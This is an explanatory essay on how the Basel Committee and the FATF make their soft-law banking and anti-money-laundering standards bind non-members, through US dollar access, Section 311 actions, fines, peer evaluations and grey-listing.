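# How financial standard-setting clubs make their rules binding on non-members

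## The Basel Committee, the FATF and rules without treaty force

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes the world's main rules on bank capital, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) writes those on money laundering. The Basel Committee brings together central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, including territories such as Hong Kong that run their own financial systems without being states. The FATF has 40 members. Both bodies are standard-setting clubs, meaning that they restrict their membership but also intend their rules for non-members, the countries and territories without a seat.

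Neither club can legally oblige anyone to follow its rules. The Basel Committee's charter (2018) states that its decisions "do not have legal force". The FATF's *Mandate* (2019), which sets out the body's tasks and procedures, states that it creates no legal rights or obligations. Most of the world still applies the rules. By the Basel Committee's own account, virtually every country with internationally active banks eventually introduced the first Basel capital standard. The FATF (2026) counts over 200 jurisdictions in the network that works to its standards, more than 160 of which have no seat of their own. The puzzle is why governments rewrite their banking laws to suit committees that they do not belong to and that cannot compel them.

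### The Basel Committee

The central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), a group of rich industrial economies, set up the Committee at the end of 1974. According to the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in its *History*, the collapse that year of Bankhaus Herstatt in West Germany and Franklin National Bank in the United States showed how poorly banks' business abroad was supervised. The BIS, an institution in Basel that serves central banks, houses the Committee's secretariat. By its own chronology, it opened in May 1930.

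The Committee's first agreement, the Concordat of 1975, divided the supervision of a bank's foreign branches between the bank's home country and the country where the branch was located. Capital became the Committee's main subject only in the 1980s, when the Latin American debt crisis raised fears that large banks had too little of it for the risks they ran. A bank's capital is, roughly, its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Members also worried that a country demanding more capital than its neighbours would put its own banks at a disadvantage. In 1988, a year after American and British regulators reached their own agreement, the Committee issued the accord now known as Basel I. It called for banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets (each asset multiplied by a percentage for its risk) by the end of 1992.

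Basel II followed in 2004. It kept a capital minimum, but also required supervisors to review how each bank judged its own capital needs and banks to disclose enough for markets to judge them too. With Basel III, begun in 2010 after the financial crisis, the Committee demanded better-quality capital and capped banks' borrowing regardless of the risk weights of their assets. It also wrote its first liquidity minimums, one of which requires a bank to hold enough cash or near-cash to get through 30 days of stress.

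The Committee's membership has grown from the G10 countries to 45 institutions in 28 jurisdictions, plus eight observers, according to KNF's *International organizations*, a page kept by Poland's financial supervisor. The Committee gives "due regard" to how much a country's banks matter to international financial stability when it admits new members. A country with a small banking sector therefore has a poor case for a seat, however much the rules affect it. The members decide by consensus, so any of them can in principle hold up a text. For major decisions, they also seek the endorsement of a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision.

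Basel Committee members promise to put the standards into their domestic rules by an agreed date and to let other members review the outcome. The standards are minimums, and the Committee expects members to apply them in full to internationally active banks. Since 2012 it has run the reviews through a Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme, and by 2016 it had assessed every member's capital rules. *Basel Committee at 50*, a retrospective by the Indian economic research institute NCAER, records that some jurisdictions found the assessments overly mechanical.

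Non-members make no commitments under the charter, but the Committee must open every draft standard to public comment, normally for 90 days, and outside supervisors can respond to new plans early through the Basel Consultative Group. Supervisors from outside the G10 had a larger role in one case, helping to draft the 1997 *Core principles for effective banking supervision*, a list of 25 things that a sound supervisory system needs. But members have always made the final decision on the capital standards.

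### The FATF

Leaders of the G7, the seven large industrial democracies, created the FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989 in response to the drug trade. Traffickers could then move their profits through banks and across a border before any one government could follow. The task force started with 16 members, according to FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), a history for its thirtieth anniversary: the G7 countries, the European Commission, and eight more countries (Australia, Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland). The founders invited the eight for their expertise and, as the FATF (1990) explained in presenting its first report, to reflect the views of others with a particular concern in the matter. All eight were wealthy, and none of the countries where the drugs came from was a member.

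The FATF now lists 38 member jurisdictions, including Russia, whose membership the others suspended in February 2023. Two organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council, are also members, which brings the total to 40. The FATF announced that total when Indonesia joined in October 2023, in a statement republished by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit. Some countries take part only through one of the two organisations, which gives them limited protection from being listed. In February 2026 the FATF put Kuwait, which belongs to the Gulf Cooperation Council, on the grey list, its public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring.

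The FATF Recommendations date from 1990 and originally numbered 40. In outline, a country must make money laundering a crime and require banks to find out who really owns the money they handle and to report suspicious transactions. It must also run a financial intelligence unit, which receives and analyses those reports. The duty to report also covers businesses such as casinos, estate agents and dealers in precious metals. The FATF added rules against financing terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in 2012 it added rules against financing weapons of mass destruction. It was a temporary body for thirty years, until 2019, when its ministers gave it a mandate with no end date.

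The FATF's plenary, a meeting of its members held at least three times a year, makes decisions by consensus. It adopts the standards and chooses new members. It also decides which countries are added to or removed from the grey list, according to Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (FIA, 2025). Member countries commit to "endorse and fully implement" the Recommendations and to undergo mutual evaluation, a peer review of their laws and practice that the FATF publishes.

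Most non-members belong to one of nine FATF-style regional bodies, whose members commit to the same standards and undergo the same kind of review. The regional bodies are associate members of the FATF, and their delegates may attend the plenary's closed sessions and help to develop new standards, but under the FATF's mandate the plenary consists only of full members. The FATF has recently tried to involve non-members more, through non-voting guests and a new consultative Global Strategy Group. At the June 2026 plenary, the FATF (2026) reported, Jamaica and Nigeria took part as guests representing their own countries, and the group brought the heads of the regional bodies together with the FATF's president.

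The two clubs treat non-members differently. The Basel Committee asks its members to implement its standards in full, and offers to consult non-members, promote the standards to them and monitor implementation. The FATF's ministers call for full implementation worldwide and promise to "hold to account" jurisdictions that fall short, including those that did not help write the rules. Non-members therefore probably face more direct pressure over money laundering than over bank capital, and probably adopt the Basel standards for other reasons.

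### Soft law, and what "binding" means

Lawyers call rules of this kind soft law, meaning written rules that create no legal duty between states but that states expect one another to follow. *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* explains that the Basel charter is not a treaty and that the Committee has no legal personality. Countries outside the Committee apply its standards anyway. The legal commentary *Financial Action Task Force Mandate* (2015) notes that the drafters of the FATF's previous mandate never used the word "parties", the usual term for states that have signed a treaty. Governments take care to keep such rules non-binding. In April 2026, the *Ministerial Declaration of the Financial Action Task Force* (2026) renewed ministers' promise of full implementation. The European Commission needed the member states' approval before it could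 sign, and the Council of the European Union (2026) classed the text as a "non-binding instrument" in a notice on the declaration.

Soft law can become binding. Once a parliament or a central bank has written a Basel ratio into domestic rules, a local bank that ignores it breaks the law, even though the ratio remains non-binding between states. Occasionally an international body with legal power also adopts a soft rule. In 2019 the United Nations Security Council, in Resolution 2462, made the FATF's principle that countries must criminalise all financing of terrorism binding under international law. Officials also sometimes speak as if soft rules were already binding. Dawn's *FATF suspends Russia's membership over Ukraine war* reported that the FATF barred Russia from meetings and documents but still held it accountable for its "obligation" to implement the standards, although the FATF's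 mandate creates no such legal obligation.

A practical sense of "binding" therefore explains the spread of these rules better than the legal sense does. In the practical sense, a rule binds a non-member if the non-member loses something it needs by not complying, such as a bank account in New York, a foreign bank's willingness to handle its payments, or a loan at an affordable interest rate.

On this definition, a rule can bind some countries more than others, because countries differ in what they need. A small island whose economy depends on foreign banking has far more to lose than a large country that finances itself at home. The definition also excludes governments that copy a Basel rule because their own officials think it is a good one. These governments could drop the rule without losing anything, so the number of countries that have adopted a rule does not by itself show how many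 it binds.

A club can also leave it to others to inflict the loss. The FATF's most serious measure is the black list, its public list of high-risk jurisdictions subject to a call for action. The FATF "calls on" members and "urges" everyone else to run extra checks on dealings with the listed countries and, in the worst cases, to restrict those dealings. At the end of October 2026 the list included Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. The FATF cannot close accounts in those countries itself; governments and banks do that. The American agency FinCEN, for example, told US financial institutions to consider the FATF's stance when reviewing their own policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

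### Adoption, application and result

A country can adopt a standard without applying it, or apply it with little result. For example, a standard may require banks to find out who really owns a company before opening an account for it. A country adopts this rule by passing a law. It applies the rule when bank staff ask who the owner is and turn away customers who will not answer, and when a supervisor punishes banks that do not check. The rule has its intended result if criminals then launder less money. Scholars use the term "mock compliance" for cases where a government adopts a rule but does not apply it.

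Much of the clubs' evidence of success concerns only one of these stages. In 2015 the FATF examined the laws of nearly 200 jurisdictions on terrorist financing, and 96 countries passed new legislation as a result, an impressive figure for adoption. The FATF also reports that Spain secured eight times as many convictions for money laundering in 2015 as in 2002. This is a sign of application, but it does not show whether laundering fell or policing merely increased.

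Results are much harder to establish. In 1998 Michel Camdessus, then head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), put the consensus range for money laundering at 2 to 5 percent of the world's output. Laundering could fall by half within that range without anyone being able to show it. Measurement has not improved much since. *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), the findings of a summit held by the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime (GCFFC), contrasts compliance spending of hundreds of billions of dollars a year with small recorded confiscations and a preventive effect that "goes unmeasured".

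The FATF has partly moved beyond checking what laws a country has passed. Its evaluators judge "technical compliance", which is close to adoption, separately from "effectiveness", which covers application and part of the result. They are putting more weight on results in the current round of evaluations.

The record on bank capital is easier to interpret. By September 1993 the Basel Committee could confirm that G10 banks with substantial international business met the Basel I minimum, so members had applied the rule as well as adopted it. The Committee itself judged that banks still entered the 2007–09 crisis with too much debt and too little liquidity. Some countries were by then moving to Basel II on varying timetables, so the crisis is not a clean test of either set of rules. Doubts had also arisen about how the rules were applied. When the Committee studied how banks calculated their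 risk-weighted assets, it found a "worrying degree of variability", which meant that two banks reporting the same capital ratio might not have been equally safe.

### How the rules reach non-members

The rules reach non-members by six main routes. These overlap, since a bad review can lead to a listing, and a listing can alarm a bank.

| Route | How it works |
|---|---|
| Access to the dollar system | Regulators in the United States and other large markets can make a foreign bank's entry depend on the rules in its home country. |
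| Peer review | Officials from other countries examine a non-member's laws and practice and publish ratings. |
| Public listing | The FATF names countries with serious gaps and, in the gravest cases, asks all states to restrict dealings with them. |
| Decisions of private banks | Foreign banks run more checks, charge more or close accounts where they see a risk. |
| IMF and World Bank assessments | Staff of the two institutions measure a country's financial system against the standards. |
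| Competition for investment | Governments adopt the rules to reassure investors and rating agencies, or to keep up with rival financial centres. |

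## How access to American banks and dollars backs the standards

A Kenyan importer who owes dollars to a supplier in Vietnam will usually pay through New York. The importer's bank and the supplier's bank each keep an account at a bank there, and the payment lowers one balance and raises the other. If the accounts are at different New York banks, those banks settle over Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs, or CHIPS, which a group of large banks owns. A bank that holds accounts and makes payments for a foreign bank is called a correspondent bank. Most correspondents for dollars operate under American law, so the United States can stop a payment between two other countries without either country's consent.

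American law also requires correspondent banks to assess the laundering risk of each foreign bank's account and to monitor it. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that enforces these rules, sets out this duty in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) against Bank of America. The penalties on Bank of America totaled more than $1.21 billion, according to the U.S. Treasury, so an American bank has good reason to drop a foreign client it cannot vouch for.

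Part of this law can turn a FATF listing into a legal duty for American banks, although it doesn't name the FATF. American banks must run extra checks on banks licensed in any country that an intergovernmental group has designated as uncooperative on money laundering, provided that the United States belongs to the group and its representative agrees with the designation.

Foreign banks also want their own offices in New York, where they can borrow dollars and lend to American companies. The United States decides who may open one, and it used this power to spread bank capital rules before it used access to dollar payments to fight money laundering.

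### The 1987 agreement and the pressure on Japan

American regulators published a plan for risk-based capital rules in January 1986. Most banks that commented supported it in principle, according to *The Risk-based Capital Agreement* (1987), an article in the New York Fed's quarterly review. Many objected, though, that foreign banks without similar requirements could undercut them. That autumn the regulators set the plan aside and began working with the Bank of England, which already weighted assets by risk.

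The United States and Britain announced a joint proposal on 8 January 1987. The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain, US chart regulations to ease risks in global banking* reported that Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve's chairman, and Robin Leigh-Pemberton, the Bank of England's governor, had pushed for it. In the Bank of England and Federal Reserve's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987), the regulators said they hoped other countries would follow.

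Other countries could not easily reject the rule, because no large international bank could ignore both New York and London. If regulators in the two centres applied it to every bank doing business there, a Japanese or German bank would have to meet a standard its own government had not written, or leave. Other governments could do better by joining the talks and changing the terms.

Japan had the most to change. Its banks owned large shareholdings, bought long before at low prices, that they could sell at a profit to cover losses. Tokyo's guidelines let international banks count 70% of these unrealised gains, known as hidden reserves, as capital. The American and British standards did not recognise them. The Basel Committee took up the Anglo-American text in April 1987. Its own proposal, published that December, counted 45% of hidden reserves, and only towards the second, weaker tier of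 capital.

### What the 1988 Accord was for

Ethan Kapstein, a political scientist who wrote one of the first studies of the Accord in 1989, saw it as a solution to a problem regulators shared. They all wanted safer banks but feared acting alone, and a common minimum standard let them act at once. Kapstein did not deny that Britain and the United States had applied pressure, but he thought the pressure served a purpose the other regulators shared.

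Oatley and Nabors (*Redistributive Cooperation*, 1998) argued that the Accord moved costs onto foreign banks. After the Latin American debt crisis, Congress was under pressure to make American banks hold more capital, but the banks objected to bearing a cost that their Japanese competitors did not. Imposing the same cost on Japanese banks settled the domestic dispute. In their account, other governments would have preferred no agreement at all, and signed only because American market power ruled that out.

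The two explanations predict different winners. If the Accord shifted costs to Japan, shares in Japanese banks should have fallen when investors learned its terms. Quillin, drawing on econometric work by John Wagster, finds that investors saw the Accord as a victory for Japanese banks. Japanese officials also had considerable influence on the final draft. This is evidence against Oatley and Nabors's account of the result, but they could still be right about the motive, since a government can try to burden its rivals and fail.

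American regulators began work in 1985 because they worried about risks their capital rules ignored, such as guarantees and currency contracts that did not appear on balance sheets. They turned to other countries only after their own banks complained about competition. Washington therefore wanted a capital rule for safety, but much of its interest in having everyone else adopt one came from concern about competition.

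*How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* observes that much of the later literature took Kapstein's narrative as its starting point, so the fact that many scholars repeat it adds less support than it might seem. Japan's negotiators had fought for and won the inclusion of hidden reserves, but those reserves shrank as Tokyo share prices more than halved between the end of 1989 and the summer of 1992.

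### The 1991 entry law

The Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act of 1991 extended the pressure that members of the Basel Committee had faced in 1987 to governments outside the committee. Congress passed the act after the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which was legally based in Luxembourg, ran its business from London and operated in about 70 countries. No single supervisor could see the whole bank, and BCCI had secretly gained control of a large bank in Washington.

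Before 1991, a foreign bank could open a branch with a licence from a single American state. Since then it has also needed the Federal Reserve's approval. The Federal Reserve asks whether authorities in the bank's home country supervise its worldwide business as a whole, which the Basel Committee had been urging supervisors to do since the early 1980s. It also considers whether the home country's capital rules are consistent with the Basel standard, and what the country does about money laundering. Weak rules at home can therefore block the expansion of a bank from a non-member country, which gives the bank a reason to lobby its government for better ones.

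Chinese banks first passed a softer version of this test. A 1996 amendment allowed the Federal Reserve to admit a bank whose home authorities were still "actively working" towards full supervision, and China Merchants Bank and the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) won approval for New York branches on that basis in 2007 and 2008. The Federal Reserve did not find that ICBC met the full standard until 2012. The Chinese government was overhauling bank supervision for its own reasons in those years, so the American test probably explains only part of the improvement. The test also puts no pressure on countries whose banks have no plans to open in the United States, including many of the poorest.

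### Section 311

Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in October 2001, lets the Treasury act against foreign banks that have no presence in the United States. As FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group* (2025) explains, the Treasury needs no conviction, only "reasonable grounds" to conclude that a country, a bank or a type of transaction is of "primary money laundering concern". FinCEN publishes the finding with a proposed rule, takes comments and may then make the rule final. The lighter measures require American banks to collect information. The heaviest, known as the fifth special measure, forbids them to hold a correspondent account for the target. American banks must also guard against the target's payments arriving through other foreign banks' accounts, so those banks have reason to avoid the target too.

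Washington first used the power against Nauru and Ukraine, two countries the FATF had already singled out. Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, had licensed some 400 banks that had no offices there. The FATF called for countermeasures against it in December 2001, and a year later the Treasury made findings against both countries. Ukraine changed its laws within weeks, and the Treasury withdrew that finding in April 2003. Nauru abolished its shell banks. FinCEN dropped the Nauru case in 2008 without issuing a final rule, according to its table of actions, *Special Measures for Jurisdictions, Financial Institutions, or International Transactions*.

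Most of the targets in that table, which runs to June 2026, are single firms. The only later cases concerning whole countries are those of Burma, Iran and North Korea.

Banco Delta Asia was a small family-owned bank in Macau, which had no FATF seat. In September 2005 FinCEN, a US Treasury bureau, accused the bank of handling illicit money for North Korea and proposed to cut it off from American banks. Depositors withdrew about a third of their money within days. The Macau authorities took over the bank's management and froze roughly $25 million in North Korean accounts, and banks elsewhere in Asia dropped their North Korean clients. All this happened before the rule became final in March 2007. By then the US government wanted the frozen money returned as part of a nuclear deal, but it could not find a commercial bank willing to transfer it. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York and Russia's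 central bank eventually handled the transfer.

On 13 February 2018, FinCEN announced a finding against ABLV, one of Latvia's largest banks, and proposed a rule that never became final. Depositors fled, the bank lost its access to dollars, and within two weeks the European Central Bank had declared it failing. ABLV then lost its licence, which LexBlog cites as the main development behind FinCEN's withdrawal of the finding in 2024. Latvia, also outside the FATF, barred its banks from serving many kinds of shell company within three months. The Latvian Ministry of Finance's *FinCEN* (2024) presented the withdrawal as proof that the government's reforms had worked, although closing the bank had by itself removed the immediate risk.

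The Treasury has used this power often recently. In October 2025 it finalised a rule against Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, in February 2026 it proposed one against MBaer, a Swiss bank whose licence the Swiss supervisor had revoked three weeks earlier. That proposal added little to what Switzerland had already done.

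The United Arab Emirates (UAE) takes part in the FATF only through the Gulf Cooperation Council. In August 2026 FinCEN proposed to cut off the UAE branches of Banque Misr, an Egyptian state bank, from American banks. It alleged that 103 Iranian front companies had moved $1.8 billion through those branches (Pape, 2026, *U.S. banks may need to blacklist UAE branches of Banque Misr*). The UAE's central bank ordered an urgent investigation (The National, 2026, *UAE Central Bank orders urgent probe into Banque Misr branches*). Banque Misr then agreed to sell its UAE business to another Egyptian state bank (Njiraini, 2026, *Egypt-UAE Banking Ties Tested by US Sanctions Threat*).

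On 2 December FinCEN made a similar proposal against the UAE branches of Pakistan's United Bank Limited, over more than $775 million in suspected Iranian business (Lawder, Shahid and Maccioni, *US Treasury moves to block UAE branches of Pakistan's United Bank Limited*, 2026). The proposal does not cover the bank's head office or its branches elsewhere (Newsroom America, *FinCEN Proposes Cutting UAE Branches of Pakistan's United Bank Limited*, 2026). The UAE's central bank soon announced that it had also found violations at the bank (Varghese, *UAE Central Bank finds anti-money laundering violations at United Bank, weighs action*).

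In both cases local supervisors acted before any American rule took effect, much as they had in Macau and Latvia. The proposal itself causes most of the harm, because other banks will not wait to learn whether the accusation is right. The comment period on the United Bank proposal lasts 30 days, and a bank can lose its depositors much sooner.

The United States chooses its targets according to its own priorities. The FATF took the UAE off its grey list in February 2024, by a consensus that included the United States. The Treasury dates the suspected Iranian transactions at both banks from January 2024. A country's system can improve while two of its banks misbehave, but the Treasury was plainly pursuing its own campaign against Iran rather than acting on a FATF decision. The Treasury can also drop a case for domestic reasons, as it did in October 2026, when FinCEN withdrew a proposed measure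 on services that disguise the origin of cryptocurrency, citing the administration's deregulatory agenda (FinCEN 2026).

### Fines on foreign banks

Prosecutors can also punish a foreign bank directly. They usually claim jurisdiction because the payments cleared through New York, even if the customer, the bank and the goods were all elsewhere. The bank could contest this in court, but a conviction or the loss of its New York licence might cost it far more than a fine, so it nearly always settles.

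BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, pleaded guilty in 2014 to moving billions of dollars through the American financial system for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients under US sanctions. It paid almost $9 billion, and New York's bank regulator barred some of its business lines from clearing dollars through New York for a year. This is the most famous of the fines, but it is poor evidence that the United States enforces the clubs' rules, since the sanctions were American and the FATF has never asked France to join the embargo on Cuba.

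The treatment of Standard Chartered, a British bank with most of its business in Asia and Africa, comes closer. In August 2012 New York's regulator threatened its licence over Iranian payments, and the bank paid $667 million to state and federal authorities that year. In 2014 it paid another $300 million because it had failed to repair the system meant to flag suspicious payments. The FATF standards require such monitoring. In 2019 it paid about $1.1 billion more in a settlement with American and British authorities.

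The fines are imposed on banks rather than governments, so they affect non-members mainly by making banks more cautious. Banks respond, for example, by closing accounts in countries that look risky. Some fines have little to do with laundering itself. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) notes that Swedbank's $50 million penalty in July 2026 was for withholding information from New York's regulator.

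### Whether the clubs only carry American power

Simmons (2001) argues in *The International Politics of Harmonization* that whether a dominant financial centre presses other countries to copy its rules depends on whether they gain by copying them and whether the centre suffers if they do not. A bank that looks short of capital pays more to borrow, so governments have some reason to copy a capital standard without being pressed. A small haven, however, can earn fees from dirty money while the harm falls elsewhere. It would lose income by copying rules against laundering, so the dominant centre has to press it to do so. The American record fits this account well. The law used control of entry to promote sound supervision, while the United States threatened those accused of laundering with exclusion from the dollar.

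Daniel Drezner argues in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that the power behind global standards comes from market size. He writes that the United States and the European Union can make a global standard work if they agree, and that they choose a small club to write it when many other governments would object. If they disagree, rival standards result. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman put more weight on networks in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Payments pass through a few hubs, and a state that controls a hub can monitor the payments and shut others out.

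European governments inadvertently tested the two views after the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. Britain, France and Germany wanted trade with Iran to continue, so in 2019 they set up a company called INSTEX to handle payments without dollars. It completed one transaction and closed in 2023, because European firms and banks would not risk losing their access to America. In this case, control of the dollar hub mattered more than the size of the European market, and Washington did not need a club to exercise that control.

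The United States did not always get its way inside a standard-setting club. The Basel Committee's compromise on hidden reserves gave Japan more than American and British rules had allowed. FATF members suspended countermeasures against Iran in 2016 and did not fully restore them until February 2020, well after Washington had begun its "maximum pressure" campaign. These defeats were over terms and timing, but neither club has adopted a major standard against determined American opposition. A campaign against tax havens lost much of its force when Washington withdrew its support in 2001.

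The strong claim is more clearly wrong about what the clubs added. Alone, the United States could have imposed its 1986 capital plan on its own banks and on foreign banks in New York, but not on banks competing with American ones in Frankfurt or Tokyo. American banks complained about this gap. The Accord applied to those foreign competitors because their own governments wrote it into domestic rules and enforced it.

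Enforcing money laundering rules requires cooperation from many governments. The US Treasury can shut one bank out of the dollar system with an announcement, but it cannot supervise the banks of 200 jurisdictions or keep their laws under review. The FATF and its regional bodies supply the common standards and the foreign officials who check compliance. They also review the United States. In 2016 the evaluators found it non-compliant on identifying who owns companies, but no foreign government could threaten to cut it off from dollars in response.

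## How the FATF evaluates and lists countries that did not write its rules

The FATF can have nearly every country in the world reviewed on a regular timetable and publicly name those that do badly, though it cannot shut a bank out of New York. For most non-members, the review begins in a regional body.

### The nine regional bodies

Caribbean governments formed the first FATF-style regional body in the early 1990s. In 1997 the Council of Europe, an organisation concerned with law and human rights, set up the committee now called MONEYVAL to review its member states that had no FATF seat. The Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (APG) was formed the same year. Four more bodies followed around 2000, for Latin America, West Africa, Central Africa, and eastern and southern Africa. Bodies for Eurasia and for the Middle East and North Africa followed in 2004. Some regional bodies belong to older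 organisations. The West African body, GIABA, is an institution of the Economic Community of West African States (GIABA 2026). FATF members also sit in several of the regional bodies. The United States, Japan and Australia belong to the APG, for example, so some of the countries that wrote the rules also help review other countries in the region.

A government that stays out of its regional body to avoid being evaluated risks being listed. Under the evaluation procedures that the FATF (2024) updated in October 2024, a country becomes subject to review for listing if it takes part in neither the FATF nor a regional body, or if it fails to publish its evaluation on time.

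The FATF and the regional bodies each evaluate their own members. A country that belongs to both the FATF and a regional body has a joint evaluation, for which the FATF supplies three assessors and the regional body one or two. The FATF discusses the report first, and its view normally prevails. The regional bodies have little freedom to design their own evaluations. Under the FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up*, they should use the same procedures as the FATF or similar ones. When the FATF changed its methods in 2022, the eastern and southern African body revised its own to match (ESAAMLG 2025).

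Non-members have more say over listing than over the standards. The FATF's International Co-operation Review Group (ICRG) recommends which countries to list, but it leaves the technical work to regional sub-groups called Joint Groups. Trained experts from any FATF or regional-body member may take part. Two people chair each group, one for the FATF and one for the regional bodies. If a Joint Group agrees on a proposal, the plenary can change it only by consensus. But FATF members can send experts to every Joint Group, so non-members cannot settle a case among themselves. A country under review may attend only the discussion of its own report.

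### A mutual evaluation from start to finish

The assessed country and the FATF's secretariat agree on a timetable at least 18 months before the plenary that will discuss the country's evaluation report. The country has to prove that it meets the standards and that its system works. A government that fights money laundering competently but keeps poor statistics can therefore score badly.

The assessment team usually has five or six officials from other governments, including at least one specialist each in law, finance and law enforcement. Seven months before the visit, the country sends the team its new laws and an account of the money-laundering risks it faces. Around the same time, the secretariat asks other governments how well the country has cooperated with them, and the country may respond to their reports. The assessors then write a short note on which areas deserve more or less attention.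 For instance, a country with a large property market and few casinos might expect more questions about estate agents.

The assessors judge the laws mostly from documents, and send the country a first draft of their findings on the laws about five months before they visit. A month later the country submits its evidence on results, such as convictions, confiscations and case studies. Only laws in force by the end of the visit count towards the ratings, so governments have a strong reason to hurry bills through parliament before the assessors leave.

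The visit takes 13 to 16 working days, including nine or ten days of meetings with ministries, police, prosecutors, supervisors and private firms. The assessors can ask to see bankers without an official in the room. The host government provides an office and interpreters, and has to guard against listening devices. On the last day the team hands over a written summary of its main findings.

At least 29 weeks then pass before the plenary. The country comments on a first draft and again on a second, which three outside reviewers also read. The reviewers check that the assessors have applied the standards as other teams have, but they cannot change the text. The assessors and the country then meet to resolve what disagreements they can. Every delegation receives the report six weeks before the plenary, and a working group picks out five to seven disputed points.

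The plenary discusses the report for three or four hours. The many rounds of comment let a government bargain over its ratings, and a skilled delegation probably gains from that. It can gain only so much in the plenary, which changes the draft only by consensus, so no single delegation, friendly or hostile, can change a rating. The regional bodies hold similar discussions in their own plenaries.

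### Laws and results

The report gives a country two sets of scores. For technical compliance, the assessors rate it compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant with each of the 40 Recommendations. For effectiveness, they give a rating of high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 "immediate outcomes", which describe what a working system should achieve. Two of these outcomes are that the country investigates money laundering and punishes offenders, and that it deprives criminals of their proceeds.

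Effectiveness usually takes longer to improve than the law, since a country that has never convicted a professional launderer needs trained investigators and willing courts. The effectiveness score is the better guard against mock compliance, but it relies more on judgement because assessors have no formula for how many prosecutions a country of a given size should bring.

The FATF began its current round of evaluations, the fifth, in 2024. According to the FATF (2022), the round will last six years and start with the countries that have the oldest evaluations, the greatest risks and the largest financial sectors. Each report now includes Key Recommended Actions, normally no more than two or three for each weak outcome, and the country has three years to carry them out. If it fails, further measures follow automatically. Assessors re-examine a Recommendation in depth only where the country's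 law or the standard has changed, which leaves more time to assess results. They can still reopen an old finding if leaving an error uncorrected would damage what the FATF calls in its procedures "the FATF brand".

Many non-members have not yet been evaluated under the new method. The FATF lets each regional body finish its previous round of evaluations first, so for some years two countries with similar systems may be evaluated under different methods.

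### What sends a country to the listing review

After adopting a report, the FATF refers the country to the ICRG if its scores meet any one of the four conditions below. These come from the procedures of October 2024, which the FATF amended again in June 2026.

| What the assessors rated | Result that leads to referral |
|---|---|
| All 40 Recommendations | 15 or more rated partially compliant or non-compliant |
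| Recommendations 3, 5, 6, 10, 11 and 20 | Three or more of the six rated partially compliant or non-compliant |
| The 11 outcomes, counting moderate and low ratings | Nine or more rated moderate or low, including at least two rated low |
| The 11 outcomes, counting low ratings only | Six or more rated low |

The six Recommendations in the second row cover the basics: money laundering and terrorist financing as crimes, the freezing of terrorists' assets, and banks' duties to identify customers, keep records and report suspicions. The criterion in the first row is stricter than in the previous round, when a country needed 20 poor ratings to meet it.

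A country can be referred even if its laws are good. Suppose assessors find a country compliant or largely compliant with 30 Recommendations, including all six of the basic ones, and partially compliant with the other ten. It passes both legal tests, but the FATF will still refer it if assessors also rate it moderate on seven outcomes and low on two.

Countries can also enter the listing process for reasons other than their scores. Any delegation to the FATF or a regional body can nominate a country it has direct and specific knowledge of, for example because the country consistently refuses to help foreign investigators. In October 2026 the FATF also announced a separate review of places with significant cryptocurrency business, with the first results due in June 2027. According to 品傳媒's *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, the FATF has not said which jurisdictions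 it will examine or exactly how it will choose them.

A referred country does not always go on to active review, which can end in listing. Since October 2024 the FATF has given priority to its own members, to countries that the World Bank classes as high-income, and to countries with more than $10 billion in broad money (roughly, cash and bank deposits), up from $5 billion. High-income countries with no more than two banks no longer get priority because of their income. Countries below the thresholds go into a pool, where their regional bodies follow their progress. The ICRG can still take any of them out of the pool if a delegation raises a concern.

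The FATF made these changes to relieve the poorest countries, and expected the changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round. Nobody can check that forecast until the regional bodies have evaluated their members. When it announced the changes, the FATF (2024) promised not to prioritize a least developed country, a category the United Nations defines, unless the FATF agreed that the country posed a significant risk. Under its procedures, however, a least developed country above the $10 billion line goes into the pool only if the ICRG reaches consensus that the country does not pose such a risk. A single objecting delegation could therefore keep a poor country under active review.

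### Observation, action plan and exit

A country under active review first gets an observation period, normally 12 months but usually two years for a least developed country. If it has largely completed its key actions by the end, the FATF closes the review without listing the country. For a FATF member, the period starts when the plenary adopts the country's report. For a non-member, it starts when the FATF approves the list of actions, which the Joint Group may amend before approval.

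If too much remains undone, the Joint Group consults the country and draws up an action plan with a deadline for each item. The FATF then asks the country for a "high-level political commitment" to the plan. Once the country has made this commitment and the plenary has adopted the plan, the FATF adds the country to the grey list.

Formally, every grey-listed country has consented to its plan, but it did so knowing what could follow a refusal. If a government refuses to commit, the FATF can issue a separate statement calling on its members to have their banks apply enhanced due diligence, meaning extra checks on customers or payments they consider risky. If the government still refuses, the FATF can call for countermeasures. A country that accepts a plan and then neglects it faces the same escalation. From about a year after the commitment, the ICRG can at any time find progress insufficient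 if most of the items are unfinished past their deadlines.

Listed countries normally report at every second plenary, or at every plenary once most items are overdue. A country with no immediate deadline may skip a report, and the FATF then leaves its old statement in place. Kuwait and Papua New Guinea both skipped a report in June 2026, according to the FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). Banks reading the list that month may therefore have seen an outdated account of the two countries' systems.

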